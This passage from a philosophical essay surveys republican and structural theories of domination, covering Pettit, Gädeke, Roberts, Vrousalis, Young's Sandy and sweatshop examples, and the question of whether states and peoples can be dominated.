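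The more serious gap is that a government might give workers reasonable alternatives without changing who owns the factories. In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor (2013) argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets, not merely tolerate them. In later work that Bryan discusses, Taylor would give every citizen a grant of capital, enforce competition law strictly and let employers dismiss workers at will. Workers could then leave a bad job, start a business or pool their grants to set up a cooperative. He says this would turn all citizens into capitalists. Others propose a basic income, which would let people live without selling their labour at all.

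Bryan replies that people can have reasonable alternatives to a job and still suffer structural domination, because they may need others' cooperation or permission to produce anything. This can be true even of people who own some productive property, such as a farmer who cannot plant her own fields without seed from the one company that sells it. Bryan therefore adds a second test, which he calls the independent production criterion.

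This moves the theory away from interference, which Gourevitch had tried to keep by saying that owners interfere with workers when they force them to sell their labour. It also brings back the danger of finding domination too easily, since hardly anyone in a modern economy can produce alone. Surgeons and nurses, for example, need each other. The worker's dependence is presumably objectionable because it is one-sided and because, as Bryan says, the owners cooperate on terms "insensitive to workers' interests". His account then relies largely on this condition rather than on the need for cooperation.

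### The market as a dominator

Roberts's claim that market forces dominate producers comes from his book *Marx's Inferno*, which argues that all of Marx's *Capital* grows out of a republican desire for freedom from domination.

A baker might think her town needs cheap plain bread more than pastries. If pastries pay better and her rent depends on what other shops in the street can earn, she will have to bake pastries or close. She can resist for a while by working faster and cutting her costs, but this puts the next baker under the same pressure. On Roberts's reading, the wrong is that she cannot act on her own judgement and has nowhere to contest the demand that overrides it, even though nobody insults her or gives her orders.

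The argument applies to a factory owner as much as to a baker. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, an article on two recent interpreters of Marx, therefore distinguishes two kinds of domination. The capitalist class dominates workers, and the market dominates through the logic of competition, which also shapes what capitalists do. A worker may be subject to both, but the owner is subject only to the second.

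This raises a difficulty if one accepts Gädeke's condition that a structure must empower some while it disempowers others. A market that constrained all producers equally would look rather like a language. Roberts could answer that a speaker who ignores a rule of grammar may start a fashion, whereas a baker who ignores prices goes out of business. He could add that real markets constrain people unequally, because a person with savings can afford to make an unprofitable choice. But this second answer suggests that the problem is unequal wealth rather than the market itself.

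Taylor and Roberts ask different questions about competition, so their conclusions are compatible even though they seem to contradict each other. Taylor asks whether any employer, buyer or seller can impose his will on another, and none can where there are many of them. Roberts asks whether people can act on their own judgement when it conflicts with prices, and strong competition makes this harder. A market could therefore protect the baker from any particular landlord or customer while leaving her less and less choice about what to bake.

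Thompson worried that, on the agential view, an owner who only does what competition requires dominates nobody. Samuel Arnold draws the opposite conclusion in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*. He argues that capitalists' power is arbitrary because the need to maximise profits frequently forces them to use it against their workers' interests. He thinks this holds even where competition for workers is strong and everyone has an unconditional income. The argument depends on counting power as arbitrary when it fails to track the interests of those subject to it. Pettit's definition instead asks whether anything outside the holder's will controls the power, and the market does control the capitalist to some extent. But the workers don't, and Pettit has always insisted that dominated people need control of their own.

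### Vrousalis on who dominates

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis thinks that domination can be structural without a structure ever dominating anyone. In *The Capitalist Cage*, he imagines a man who finds a woman in a pit and could easily get her out, but demands an extortionate price. He would have done the same to another man, so this is domination but has nothing to do with her sex. In a second version, someone pushes only women into pits, which lets men who find them make such demands. Vrousalis calls this person a regulator. Regulators, which can also be roles or norms, give domination its structure, and in this case the regulator makes it sexist.

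Vrousalis argues that a regulator can create a power without having it, just as a cathedral's roof enables the walls to support each other without being one of them. He says that people who think structures dominate "confuse grounds with subjects", meaning that they mistake what makes domination possible for whoever does the dominating. He directs this objection at anyone who holds the view, so it applies to Hasan's claim about institutions and to Roberts's claim about market forces. Market pressure does not excuse the capitalist either, just as prison guards still dominate prisoners even though rules require them to lock people up.

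Vrousalis thinks prices can guide production without giving bosses control over workers. He imagines a boss who tells a cook to make an omelette with mushrooms and not tomatoes. In a capitalist firm, the cook knows that she may get a pay rise if she obeys and lose her job if she doesn't. If the government instead taxed and redistributed all profits to make people equal, as in a scheme devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens, the cook would learn from the same instruction only that tomatoes are scarcer than mushrooms. The boss uses prices to control the cook only in the capitalist firm. If this is right, Roberts has blamed the market for something that depends on who controls people's livelihoods.

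The baker's case is harder to deal with this way because she has no boss. Even if the government equalised everyone's income, her bakery might still have to close for wasting flour. Vrousalis would say that prices then give her a good reason to stop, since other people need the flour. But Roberts's complaint was that she cannot dispute that reason, and equal incomes alone would not change that.

Unlike Lovett and Pettit, Vrousalis argues that a group can have collective power without being any kind of joint agent. He describes a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, in which a prisoner becomes a guard by squeezing through one of a few loopholes. The proportion of guards stays at about 1 per cent, though nobody planned it. Each guard keeps order because it suits him, and none needs to intend that they keep order together. Vrousalis concludes that the guards still have collective power over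 the prisoners, and that capitalists have power over workers in the same way.

Lovett and Pettit could call the guards a latent team, since everyone knows that the guards are able and willing to enforce their common interest. But members of a latent team expect each other's support, and Vrousalis allows each guard to act while expecting the others to shirk. If he is right, a few bond funds could dominate an indebted state even if no fund counted on the others to hold out. His theory would still not apply to every crowd of sellers. The guards all hold the same office and have an interest in preserving the prison, while several thousand small investors who panic in the same week may share no comparable role or interest.

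Vrousalis agrees with Gädeke's verdict on the woman who avoids men, but not with her reason for it. He thinks that the woman is dominated because of the choices she would face if she did deal with men, and that her dominators are men.

### Structures have no will

If domination means dependence on a will, norms and markets seem unable to dominate anyone, since they have no will. Gädeke can answer that sexist norms depend on many people's wills. If most people in her imagined society changed their minds about women, the woman's position would improve a great deal. She depends on what they think, much as a slave depends on what his master thinks, except that no single person could release her. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, similarly stresses that people can dominate someone even if nobody in particular does, since people produce the structure and other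 people gain power from it.

But people can uphold a structure without wanting to. Václav Havel described a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who put the regime's slogans in his shop window. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses him as an example of someone who signals his cooperation with power and also extends its reach. If most shopkeepers put up the signs only because the others did, a dissident depends on everyone's expectations about everyone else, and it is hard to find a will, accumulated or otherwise, that he depends on. Defenders of the agential view can still identify the government as the dominator in this example. A market has no such government behind it, and a seller who stops seeking profit is likely to be replaced by one who still does.

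Hasan and Roberts therefore need to reject the premise, not just reinterpret it. They can say that slavery was wrong both because the slave depended on another's will and because he was subject to rules that denied him any standing to object. They could add that people can be subject to such rules even when no master is present.

A possible modern example is warehouses where software has replaced human supervisors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the economist Yanis Varoufakis's account of algorithms that assign work, cut the paid hours of workers who miss their targets and even dismiss them. Workers typically cannot contest these decisions. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be mastery without an agent as master. But the software belongs to a firm, which could change the targets or turn it off, so Pettit can still call the firm the dominator. The case would be a stronger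 example of structural domination if no firm could turn the software off.

### Misfortune, constraint and inferiority

Structural theorists need to explain why a bad market can dominate a farmer when a ruinous drought can't. The fact that people made the market isn't enough, because people also make traffic jams and clothing fashions, which constrain almost everyone without dominating many of them. Gädeke gives the clearest answer. She looks for a pattern that gives some people power and denies it to others. This works well for sexism but is less clear for left-handed people, who use scissors and desks designed for right-handed people. The design puts them at a systematic disadvantage, but it doesn't seem to give right-handed people any authority over them.

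Icardi uses this condition to defend republicans against Kolodny, who thinks they should object to relations of inferiority instead. One of Kolodny's charges is that republicans find domination in any power that anyone could use at will. They would then have to say that a gentle giant dominates a village even if he dislikes the idea of dominating it so much that he goes to live on a hill. Icardi replies that the charge holds against Pettit but not against Gädeke. On her account, the giant dominates nobody unless social norms give him a higher standing than the villagers.

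The hard case for Kolodny is an unemployed person who is offered miserable work at very low pay. The offer adds to her options, and she can refuse it, so Pettit would not count it as interference. Icardi doubts that Kolodny can explain what is wrong with it either. Kolodny thinks inequalities of power matter less when people meet only once, when the power covers few matters or when the weaker party can leave, and all of these conditions may hold between the employer and the applicant. He also writes that one person cannot have greater power than another if the two do not interact. But the applicant was already in a weak position before she met any employer. Icardi thinks Gädeke's systemic domination describes this position better than Kolodny's theory does.

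Her defence leaves open how much disparities of regard matter. Kolodny also objects to these disparities, in which people esteem or consider some more than others. Icardi first argues that they are neither always necessary nor enough for a complaint about inferiority, because power is what matters. But in her conclusion she grants that a structural account must include them to fully capture systemic domination. It would help to know what she would say about a country that paid its unemployed well and did not look down on them, but where they had no control over the factories. Bryan could say that they still depend on the owners' permission to produce, while a theory based on standing would have much less to object to.

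### Whether wrongdoers escape blame

On Gädeke's account, a cruel husband cannot excuse himself by saying that the marriage laws, not he, dominate his wife. He dominates her because of his position, and if he also rapes her, he wrongs her in a further way that the theory of domination was not meant to measure. *Who Should Fight Domination?* similarly distinguishes the political responsibility of everyone who has a place in a dominating structure from moral responsibility for what people do within it.

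Gädeke also turns the objection against theories that look only at individual wrongdoers. Such a theory would treat a white man who mugs a Black woman in a racist and sexist society exactly like a Black woman who mugs a white man. It would imply that punishing the mugger is the remedy in both cases. That may be enough when the victim is the white man, because the police and the courts already take his side, but it would leave the Black woman just as exposed to the next mugger.

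Hasan has a harder time with this objection, because he denies that individuals dominate at all. He can blame a brutal slave owner for his brutality, but a kindly owner has not been brutal and, on Hasan's theory, has not dominated his slaves either. Hasan can still blame the kindly owner for not freeing them when he could. But to explain why that matters so much, Hasan would have to mention that their freedom depends on the owner's choice.

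## Young on structural injustice and self-determination

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young began with people who have no say in what happens to them, whereas Hasan and Pettit both begin by asking who or what holds power over the slave. She drew more on the feminist, socialist and Black movements of her time than on the Roman republic. Structural theorists often cite her examples, but parts of her work fit the agential view well.

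### Having no say

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young argues that philosophers pay too much attention to how a society distributes goods and too little to who makes its decisions. One of her cases is an Ohio city where a major employer announced that it would close its plant and put half the city out of work. Residents laughed at the idea of compensation. They minded losing their wages, but they also thought that no private company should have the right to wreck a local economy without consulting the people who lived there. Another case is a rural Massachusetts town where people organised against a huge hazardous waste plant because state law gave them no right to refuse it. Young rejects the reply that power is also a good, which a society could distribute more fairly, because she sees power as a relation between people and not a thing they own.

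Young's definition of domination follows from this. SuperSummary's study guide to *Justice and The Politics of Difference* paraphrases it as saying that people suffer domination when institutional conditions keep them from taking part in decisions about their actions or the setting in which they act. Both Pettit and Young would count the slave of a kindly master as dominated, Pettit because the master's will is unchecked and Young because the slave has no part in decisions about his own life.

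The two definitions differ on some other cases. Young mentions clerical workers who spend all day typing numbers into a computer at monitored speeds, and says their complaint would stand even if they were well paid. Suppose one of them has a strong union, can appeal against dismissal and could easily find another job, but has no say in how the firm organises its work. Her employer hardly dominates her on Pettit's account, because he cannot interfere with her at will, but she is still dominated on Young's account, because other people decide her working conditions without her.

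Young's concept of domination is much wider than Pettit's. It might seem to count almost everyone as dominated, since people take no part in most of the decisions that affect them, such as their neighbours' decisions about where to shop, which determine whether the shop on their street survives. Young limits questions of justice to institutional rules and relations that are "subject to potential collective decision". This excludes droughts, but a society could decide a great deal about its economy collectively. She would probably accept that her concept is this wide, because she thinks people should decide more of these matters together. In the Ohio case, she suggests that justice may require giving the workers and other residents the option of running the plant themselves.

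Young distinguishes domination from oppression, which keeps people from developing their abilities or expressing their needs and feelings. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter of the same book reprinted in 2014, she says that an oppressed group "need not have a correlate oppressing group". Oppression can come from stereotypes, habits and market mechanisms that well-meaning people sustain by doing their jobs. But she adds that some other group is always privileged in comparison, and that a raped woman or a locked-out worker is the victim of particular people. She claims only for oppression that no oppressing group is needed, and her later writing leaves it less clear whether domination requires a dominator.

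### Sandy

Young's best-known example is a tenant called Sandy, whose story she told in a 2003 lecture, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Sandy is a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her building in the central city to turn it into condominiums. The building is falling apart and she commutes more than three hours a day, so at first she is glad of a reason to move.

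But there are few apartments near the mall, and they are expensive. Most of the suburban apartments in her price range are on the other side of the city. She decides she needs a car, and will have to pay for it with some of the money she had meant for rent. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work, where the children will share the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. Then she finds out that she has to deposit three months' rent, as landlords typically ask. She has spent all her savings on the car, so she may soon be homeless.

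Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly. The agent who helps her search goes out of his way for her, and the landlord makes only the usual demands. Sandy has done nothing wrong either, since she has a steady job and looks after her children well. Young also denies that Sandy's trouble is bad luck, like being struck by lightning. Anyone could have predicted that a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing would have too few decent, affordable homes. Young concludes that Sandy suffers an injustice because the causes of her trouble are social.

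This last step needs more argument, because traffic jams are also predictable and have social causes but are not necessarily unjust. Young says that some readers may dispute the step and assumes it for the rest of the lecture. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) supplies part of the missing argument by arguing that no one should be so insecure about housing, particularly in an affluent society where other people benefit from the practices that cause this insecurity.

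Young also explains how people can produce such a result without planning it. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because most people think they are more comfortable than the city. When many people act on this belief, the suburbs get better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, so the belief becomes truer. Decisions planners made long ago about where to put highways and railway lines still limit where someone without a car can live. People who buy renovated apartments in the city may know they are helping to displace tenants like Sandy, but nobody can say that any one of them caused her landlord to sell.

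A defender of the agential view could still point to people with power over Sandy. Her old landlord could sell her home for his own reasons, and her next landlord may be able to do the same. Like the worker with no savings, she can turn down any one landlord but not all of them. Her position during the two months of searching is harder to describe in agential terms, since no particular landlord has power over her then, yet she is in more trouble than ever.

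Young calls what is wrong with that position structural injustice. She defines it in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), a shortened version of a 2006 article. Structural injustice exists when people's combined actions within institutions put large categories of people under threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while enabling others to dominate or giving them abundant resources. Sandy belongs to a large category of people who need cheap housing in a city where land is valuable. The threat to her is systematic because it comes from the ordinary working of the housing market, which also enriches developers and owners. If an earthquake had destroyed every home in the city, rich and poor would both have lost theirs, and the definition would not apply.

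### From a department store to a sewing room

Sandy could at least ask her city council to build cheaper housing, but many of the people who make her clothes live under governments with much less power over the industry that employs them. Young follows a supply chain that Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman described. The American department store J.C. Penney buys clothes through a US importer, Renzo, which passes the store's specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hires a Philippine clothing contractor. The contractor organises several factories, which send some of the work to people who sew at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and the firms at the top of such chains often had no legal responsibility for what happened further down.

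Most workers in such factories were female, often as young as 13 or 14, and in busy seasons they typically worked ten to sixteen hours a day. Their employers could fire them for being ill or for trying to organise a union. This is ordinary agential domination, and Young thinks courts should punish managers who break labour laws or hire thugs to beat workers.

But she also thinks a manager who pays low wages may have some defence. He sells to an exporter who presses him for a low price and fast delivery, and the exporter is under the same pressure from the brands. Other factories are trying to undercut him, and he may be close to bankruptcy. His government could set a minimum wage for him and all his competitors, but it is competing with other poor countries for the same orders. If activists closed his factory, Young thinks two more would probably open elsewhere.

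Young thinks a shopper in Ohio owes these workers justice, because obligations of justice arise when people affect one another by trading and working together, including across borders. People then set up political institutions because these dealings lead to conflict and unequal power. Many philosophers would say the shopper owes the workers charity or respect for their human rights, but not justice. John Rawls and David Miller, for example, hold that people owe one another justice only if they share a political community.

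She supports this with an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Anyone who acts relies on other people to do certain things. A shopper buying a shirt assumes that somebody has sewn it, even if she has never thought about who. Since she counts on these workers, she cannot consistently say that they are no concern of hers. Young prefers this to the view that everyone owes the same to every human being, which she considers too demanding. For Young, the shopper's obligation to the garment workers comes from her connection with them, and people with more power over the workers' conditions owe them more.

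### Domination, or exposure to it?

Young's examples leave open whether structural injustice is itself domination or only exposes people to it. Her definition favours the second reading, since she says that the victims are under "a systematic threat of domination" and that the same processes "enable others to dominate". A threat of domination is not yet domination, and the "others" could easily be Pettit's masters. On this reading, the garment industry leaves young women with few ways to earn a living except under an abusive boss, and it is the boss who dominates them. Pettit could accept this as an account of how people come to depend on someone who dominates them.

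The 1990 definition suggests the other reading. If domination means that institutions keep people from helping to decide the conditions they act in, then a woman looking for work in a garment district is already dominated, not just threatened with it. Whichever factory hires her, she will have no part in setting the prices, delivery dates or factory rules that govern her day. This brings Young close to Gädeke, who also holds that systemic domination requires no particular master.

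The word "threat" supports the first reading, since it would be an odd choice if Young thought that everyone in an unjust structure was already dominated. She also lists deprivation as an alternative to domination, and Sandy's main problem is that she is about to have nowhere to live. This reading also has a practical advantage, because activists can show that the garment industry is unjust without first showing that an industry can dominate anyone. But it does not settle the disagreement between Pettit and Gädeke. The 1990 definition better supports the claim that structures themselves dominate, but anyone who relies on it will also have to answer the worry that it counts too much as domination.

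### Two ideas of self-determination

One case in Young's work on relations between peoples fits neither reading neatly. In *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005), also included in her collection *Global Challenges* (2007), she says that the United States arguably "stands in a dominative relation to Mexico", even though it seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's internal affairs. The two societies depend on each other, but American society is much more powerful, so what Americans do narrows the options of Mexico's government and of many private actors there.

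Here we can at least name a dominator, but Young attributes the power to the US government together with private organisations based in the United States, and these do not form a single agent. Pettit would want to separate them. The government could dominate Mexico if it could close the border to Mexican goods at will, and a large American firm might dominate a Mexican town. But thousands of American companies that each decide where to buy parts would be what Lovett and Pettit call a multitude. Young treats them together because she is interested in Mexico's position, which is much the same whether its factories close because of a decision in Washington or a fall in American orders.

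Young uses the example to criticise a common idea of self-determination, which resembles Berlin's idea of freedom. According to this idea, a people is self-determining if it has a sphere of its own, usually a territory, in which outsiders have no authority and do not interfere. Young agrees that a people needs protection from outsiders who want to run its affairs. But a stronger neighbour can dominate a weaker people without crossing the border, by setting the conditions under which the weaker people has to act. A rule against interference also does not protect people whose own government or majority dominates them. It may make their position worse, because it bars outsiders who might help from intervening.

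Suppose two peoples live along a river, and the one upstream builds a dam entirely on its own land. If self-determination means non-interference, the people downstream has no right to object, although its fields will dry out. It also has the right to retaliate by closing a road on its own land that the upstream people needs. Both peoples are fully sovereign, but each is vulnerable to the other's decisions. Usually one side can hold out longer, and that side will get its way.

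Young therefore proposes understanding self-determination as non-domination. A people should be able to set and pursue its own ends, as long as it respects the others it deals with. Outsiders should normally stay out of its affairs, but if a decision may harm them, they can claim a right to negotiate over it. Both sides need a joint body, in which they have equal status, to settle such claims and deal with shared problems. This body may override a member's decision in order to stop that member from dominating another member or some of its own people. Poorer members should receive enough support to govern themselves and negotiate effectively.

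This is why she thinks interdependent peoples need shared institutions to be self-determining. If the people downstream had their own flag, army and parliament but no say over the dam, they would not control their own harvest. A river commission would take some independence from both peoples, but it would give those downstream a say in the decision that matters most to them.

Young takes indigenous peoples as her model, although writers on sovereignty often treat them as an exception. They commonly live in small communities scattered among other people, and almost none want to secede. They want control over land, resources, schools and language, and many expect the surrounding state to help pay for their governments and services. Critics think it is inconsistent to demand both self-government and a subsidy, as it would be if self-government meant being left alone. But if it means not being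 dominated, a subsidy may be necessary, because a community that cannot pay its own teachers or lawyers will have to accept whatever terms the state offers.

Such arrangements are forms of federalism, which Young describes as self-rule combined with shared rule. Her federalism includes a central government with provinces under it, but members could also deal with one another directly and hold different powers where their histories differ. A member could consist of scattered towns and neighbourhoods instead of one block of land.

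Young applied the idea to Israel and the Palestinians. She supported creating a Palestinian state, but doubted that two fully separate states could remove the inequality between peoples who lived so closely together. For example, she asked how a Palestinian state would get a fair share of the region's water and whether its workers could still reach jobs in Israel. She imagined a federation of many Jewish and Palestinian jurisdictions, some of them quite small, with equal civil and political rights for all citizens. She offered this as an ideal to guide thinking and said it was not a peace plan.

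*Politics of Difference and Nationalism*, a paper on Young's global vision, objects that weaker nations need a right to non-interference before her kind of federation can come about. A strong people that joins a federation with a weak one may keep its advantages. For example, a small member that gets most of its fuel from a large one may vote as the large one wishes, even if each has one vote on the joint body. Young could answer that she keeps non-interference as the normal rule and requires support for the poorer member. But someone has to decide when to suspend the rule, and stronger members will try to influence that decision. Her proposal works best where members depend on one another fairly equally, or where the shared institutions can make them do so.

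### Who is to blame

Young distinguishes liability for a harm, which involves fault, from a shared responsibility to change the processes that produce it. In her view, shoppers and clothing brands have the second kind of responsibility, which mainly concerns the future. She thinks blaming them is usually inappropriate and also unwise, since people who feel accused defend themselves or look for someone else to accuse. Her best-known critics accept that structural injustice exists but think she excuses too many people from blame.

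According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which Young left unfinished. Suppose a shopper has a responsibility to do something about sweatshops this year and does nothing. Next year, it seems, she is to blame for having done nothing. If Young denies this and says only that the shopper still has a responsibility to act, the shopper can neglect that responsibility all her life without ever being at fault. It is then hard to see in what sense she had a responsibility.

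The objection seems right, but Young's theory can accommodate it. The shopper can be at fault for ignoring the workers without being at fault for their injuries, much as someone who never votes may be a bad citizen without being guilty of what the government does. But it will often be hard to tell who is at fault because, as Young points out, people take part in many unjust structures and cannot work against them all. Someone who does nothing about sweatshops may be spending her weekends working on housing, so others can be fairly sure she has failed only if she has done little about any of these structures.

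*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* credits Young with directing Americans towards abolishing the military system that contributes to unjust wars. But it argues that her model plays down the fault of the American people as a political collective, which voted to continue the Iraq war when it re-elected George W. Bush. An election has a date and a result, so it is easier to assign blame for it than for the combined effect of millions of purchases.

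Maeve McKeown thinks Young's main mistake is to treat the powerful too much like everyone else. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she divides structural injustices into three kinds, according to what powerful agents could do about them. Nobody intends "pure" injustices, such as climate change, and nobody is in a position to end them. Some agents could end "avoidable" injustices, such as homelessness, but fail to do so. Powerful agents maintain "deliberate" injustices, such as sweatshops, for their own benefit. On this view, Sandy's troubles are partly the fault of a government that could have housed her, and the big clothing firms are to blame for much of what happens in their suppliers' factories.

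Young's own figures support McKeown's view. Young reports that garment workers' wages often come to less than 6 per cent of the retail price. At 6 per cent, doubling the wages behind a $20 shirt would cost $1.20 if nothing else changed. A subcontractor on the edge of bankruptcy could not pay that, but Young says the major brands usually make handsome profits. Young could reply that she already gives more responsibility to those with more power, and that she never meant to protect firms that break the law. But a brand can do all this damage lawfully, through the prices and deadlines it sets, and McKeown is surely right that it is too mild to say the brand has a larger share of a common task.

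It is less clear what makes an injustice deliberate. A brand's managers may know that their prices keep wages low, and profit from it, while sincerely wishing wages were higher. Five large brands might also be able to raise wages together when any one of them would lose customers by trying alone. Whether anyone can end the injustice then depends on whether the five can act as a group. The same difficulty arose with the creditors of an indebted state.

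An agent can also have the power to end an injustice without dominating its victims. A city government that could build cheap housing and doesn't is failing Sandy, but she can vote against it, and it may have no power to interfere with her at will. The brand's power over a seamstress in the Philippines is closer to domination, because the brand can cancel the order that keeps her factory open, and she has no vote in its decisions or in the country where its managers make them.

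## How a state or a people can be dominated

The seamstress in the Philippines can vote at home, and her government could raise the minimum wage. If foreign lenders or clothing brands can punish the government for doing that, they seem to dominate her country as well as her. But most republicans think that only individuals ultimately matter. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, notes that in 1997 Pettit still held that the victims of domination are always individual people, even when the dominator's target is a group. When Pettit turned to world politics, he had to explain how anyone could wrong a state by dominating it, and decide whether this is still wrong when the state oppresses its own people.

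### Free peoples

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defines a people as the population that a state rules and claims to speak for. The people need not share a language or culture, and the state can be as rudimentary as a tribal authority.

He offers one test for a people's freedom at home and another for its freedom abroad. The first is whether citizens who lose a political dispute can put the loss down to tough luck. Someone who didn't want a new prison in her neighbourhood can do so if the decision followed standards that all citizens help to impose on their government, rather than a hostile or partial will. The second is whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to one another, without any of them having to beg or being able to speak like a master.

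The second test matters because of the first. A democracy's parliament might want to tax a foreign mining company but drop the plan because the company's home government supplies all the country's gas and could cut it off at any time. The citizens would still elect their government, but they would no longer fully control what it does, and the foreign government would have power over them through their own laws. This is why Pettit objects to the domination of a state, though he says explicitly that he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such.

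Bodies other than states can also dominate a people. A transnational church can threaten to excommunicate people, a firm can threaten to move its factories, and an international agency can withhold aid or recognition. But outside limits do not always make a people unfree. A country that joins a treaty has accepted its limits, and no people can claim a right to empty the sea of fish. Pettit uses the term "sovereign liberties" for the choices that all peoples can exercise at the same time, and expects states to settle the list through long debate. It will be much shorter than the list European princes claimed after the seventeenth-century Westphalian treaties, which let them do more or less as they wished within their own borders.

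Pettit's reasoning works best for states that their citizens control, because a dictator's subjects have little control over their government for a foreign power to take away. He therefore gives a full claim against outside domination only to representative states, which excludes states that oppress their people or are too weak to provide basic services. A state without elections can still count as representative if it is effective and does not oppress anyone. Gädeke quotes him as saying that it "would be madness" to treat an oppressive state's independence as an ideal, since this could amount to licensing murder.

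But Pettit also says that every people has a claim against outside domination, whatever its government is like. His ideal of "globalized sovereignty" is sovereignty for every people on earth. In *A republican law of peoples*, he tries to serve both concerns. He says that peoples with representative states should set up an order in which they don't dominate one another, and should help less fortunate peoples acquire representative states and join it. It remains unclear what the people of a dictatorship can claim in the meantime if a foreign power dominates their government.

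### What members lose together

Gädeke answers this with the theory of group agents that Pettit developed with List. According to that theory, a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

Suppose three parties of equal size in a parliament must decide whether to set up a free health service. They agree that the state should do so only if it can afford the service and the hospitals can cope. The first party thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the state can afford it but the hospitals can't cope, and the third thinks the reverse. Two thirds of the members therefore believe the state can afford the service, and two thirds believe the hospitals can cope, but two thirds will vote against the service. If parliament just counted votes on each question, it would contradict itself. It needs a way to notice the conflict and revise one of its judgements, and it may end up creating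 a service that most of its members oppose.

A state's decisions depend entirely on what its members think and do, but they are not simply the sum of its members' opinions. In Gädeke's view, an outsider who dominates a group dominates its members in their capacity to reason and decide together. So she rejects the idea that a dominated state is only a large number of dominated individuals. She also rejects the idea that a nation has a mind of its own that could suffer apart from its members.

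People can lose a good deal as members of a group. Some choices can only be made collectively, such as an orchestra's choice to play Mahler's Fifth or a country's choice to have free health care. If a lender can block the health service, citizens lose a choice they could only make together. They also can't rely on keeping the service, so they may abandon it and cut public spending before the lender asks. And other states have less reason to take their joint decisions seriously. All this could happen even if each citizen has secure rights and fears neither her employer nor her neighbours. Gädeke concludes that collective domination is a wrong of its own, whereas Pettit objects to it because it weakens citizens' control over their government. In a democracy, the two explanations usually lead to the same verdict.

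Their disagreement has practical consequences under a dictatorship. Gädeke first points out that Pettit's theory of group agents requires very little of a group's members. They can be largely passive as long as the leaders have to keep them quiet, and the mere power to protest gives them some control. By this standard, many subjects of dictatorships take part in their state's decisions.

Gädeke is willing to grant the objection that people need more control over their state than over a club before they count as taking part, because a dissatisfied member can leave a club but most people cannot leave their state. But people who live under the same state can still take it over and make it their own, which is why Pettit himself calls them a potential agent. Gädeke calls this ability constitutive power, the power of a people to set up or remake the institutions through which it governs itself.

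She imagines a small country under a brutal dictator, next to a far more powerful neighbour that dominates it. A group of guerrillas overthrows the dictator and sets out to build a free state. The neighbour is as strong as before, so the new government can do only what the neighbour likes or doesn't care about. The people therefore lacked the power to create a state of their own choosing even before the revolution, when the dictator was the more obvious obstacle. A lender that can demand new institutions in exchange for urgent loans has a similar effect. Citizens can protest against the lender's policies, but they cannot bring the lender under their control as they might their own government.

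If this is right, dominating any state also dominates its people. No state should therefore be dominated, however bad its government, because the claim against domination belongs to the people rather than to a dictator who rules them.

### The autocrat and his protector

Suppose a foreign protector pays a third of an autocrat's budget, keeps a garrison outside his capital, and could replace him within a day. If it helps him crush protests, both philosophers can condemn it. Gädeke cites the political theorist Rainer Forst, who observes that people in such countries often face several dominators at once, because their rulers work with foreign powers and depend on them.

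The case is harder to judge if the protector makes the autocrat release political prisoners and reopen the newspapers. Pettit has written that we may applaud some uses of dominating control over illegitimate states, because that control may reduce domination within them.

Gädeke doubts that anyone can do this calculation reliably. Even an autocratic state may protect its citizens' contracts and currency against powerful foreigners, and critics of democracy promotion argue that elections introduced from outside often strengthen the existing elite. She also asks who would decide that the benefits are large enough. If the protector decides by itself, it is already a dominator, and good reasons do not make its power less arbitrary. Finally, domination is a lasting relationship that the protector cannot limit to one task, so the garrison that frees the prisoners this year could arrest an elected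 president next year.

Republicans will find the point about who decides hard to reject, because it applies the case of the kindly master to states. But it does little to help the prisoners. Gädeke allows outsiders to interfere within a framework of shared institutions that prevents domination, but such institutions may not exist or may take years to act. Until they act, she has to say that the protector should not have the power that freed the prisoners. She can be glad they are free and still want the garrison to leave, but this would be hard to explain to those still in prison.

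In practice, the two views are closer than this suggests. Pettit wants states to help an oppressed people only if they act together, follow standards that are already widely recognized, and aim to get that people's state to function properly. One of his reasons is that a single benefactor might come to dominate the people it helps. A lone protector with a garrison does not meet these conditions.

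Pettit and Gädeke still disagree about the standing of the autocrat's state. Pettit is willing to treat some unrepresentative states as if they were legitimate, hoping this will push them to improve. Gädeke thinks that if other states grant this status only because it is useful, they can also suspend it when it isn't, and that having this power is already a form of domination. She seems to be right, because the people under the autocrat may one day replace him, and they will then need a state that outsiders cannot take over whenever they find a good reason.

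### Equals without a sheriff

In all these cases an identifiable outsider has the power. No government exists above states to restrain such outsiders, a condition that international relations scholars call anarchy. One might think that under anarchy all states dominate one another, since no higher authority can stop a state that is able to attack another.

An example from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt supports this. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* describes it as a Wild West in which everyone is an incredibly good shot. Whoever shoots first is almost certain to kill, and nobody avenges or prosecutes the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version has just two gunslingers, exactly matched. Equal power usually seems to prevent domination because each side can threaten to retaliate, but here the victim would be dead before he could. Schmidt concludes that the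 two men dominate each other, since each can end the other's choices for good whenever he likes.

MacRae thinks this conclusion would force republicans to give up much of what they say about domination. Neither gunslinger is the other's master or has a lower status. The slave of a kindly master and the wife of a decent husband in a patriarchal society seem to have in common that someone else stands above them, which is not true of either gunslinger. MacRae also thinks a moral complaint would seem strange in some cases of equal arbitrary power, so if these count as domination, it is harder to claim that domination is always objectionable. He grants that someone could revise the concept to fit Schmidt's verdict, but the revision would be radical.

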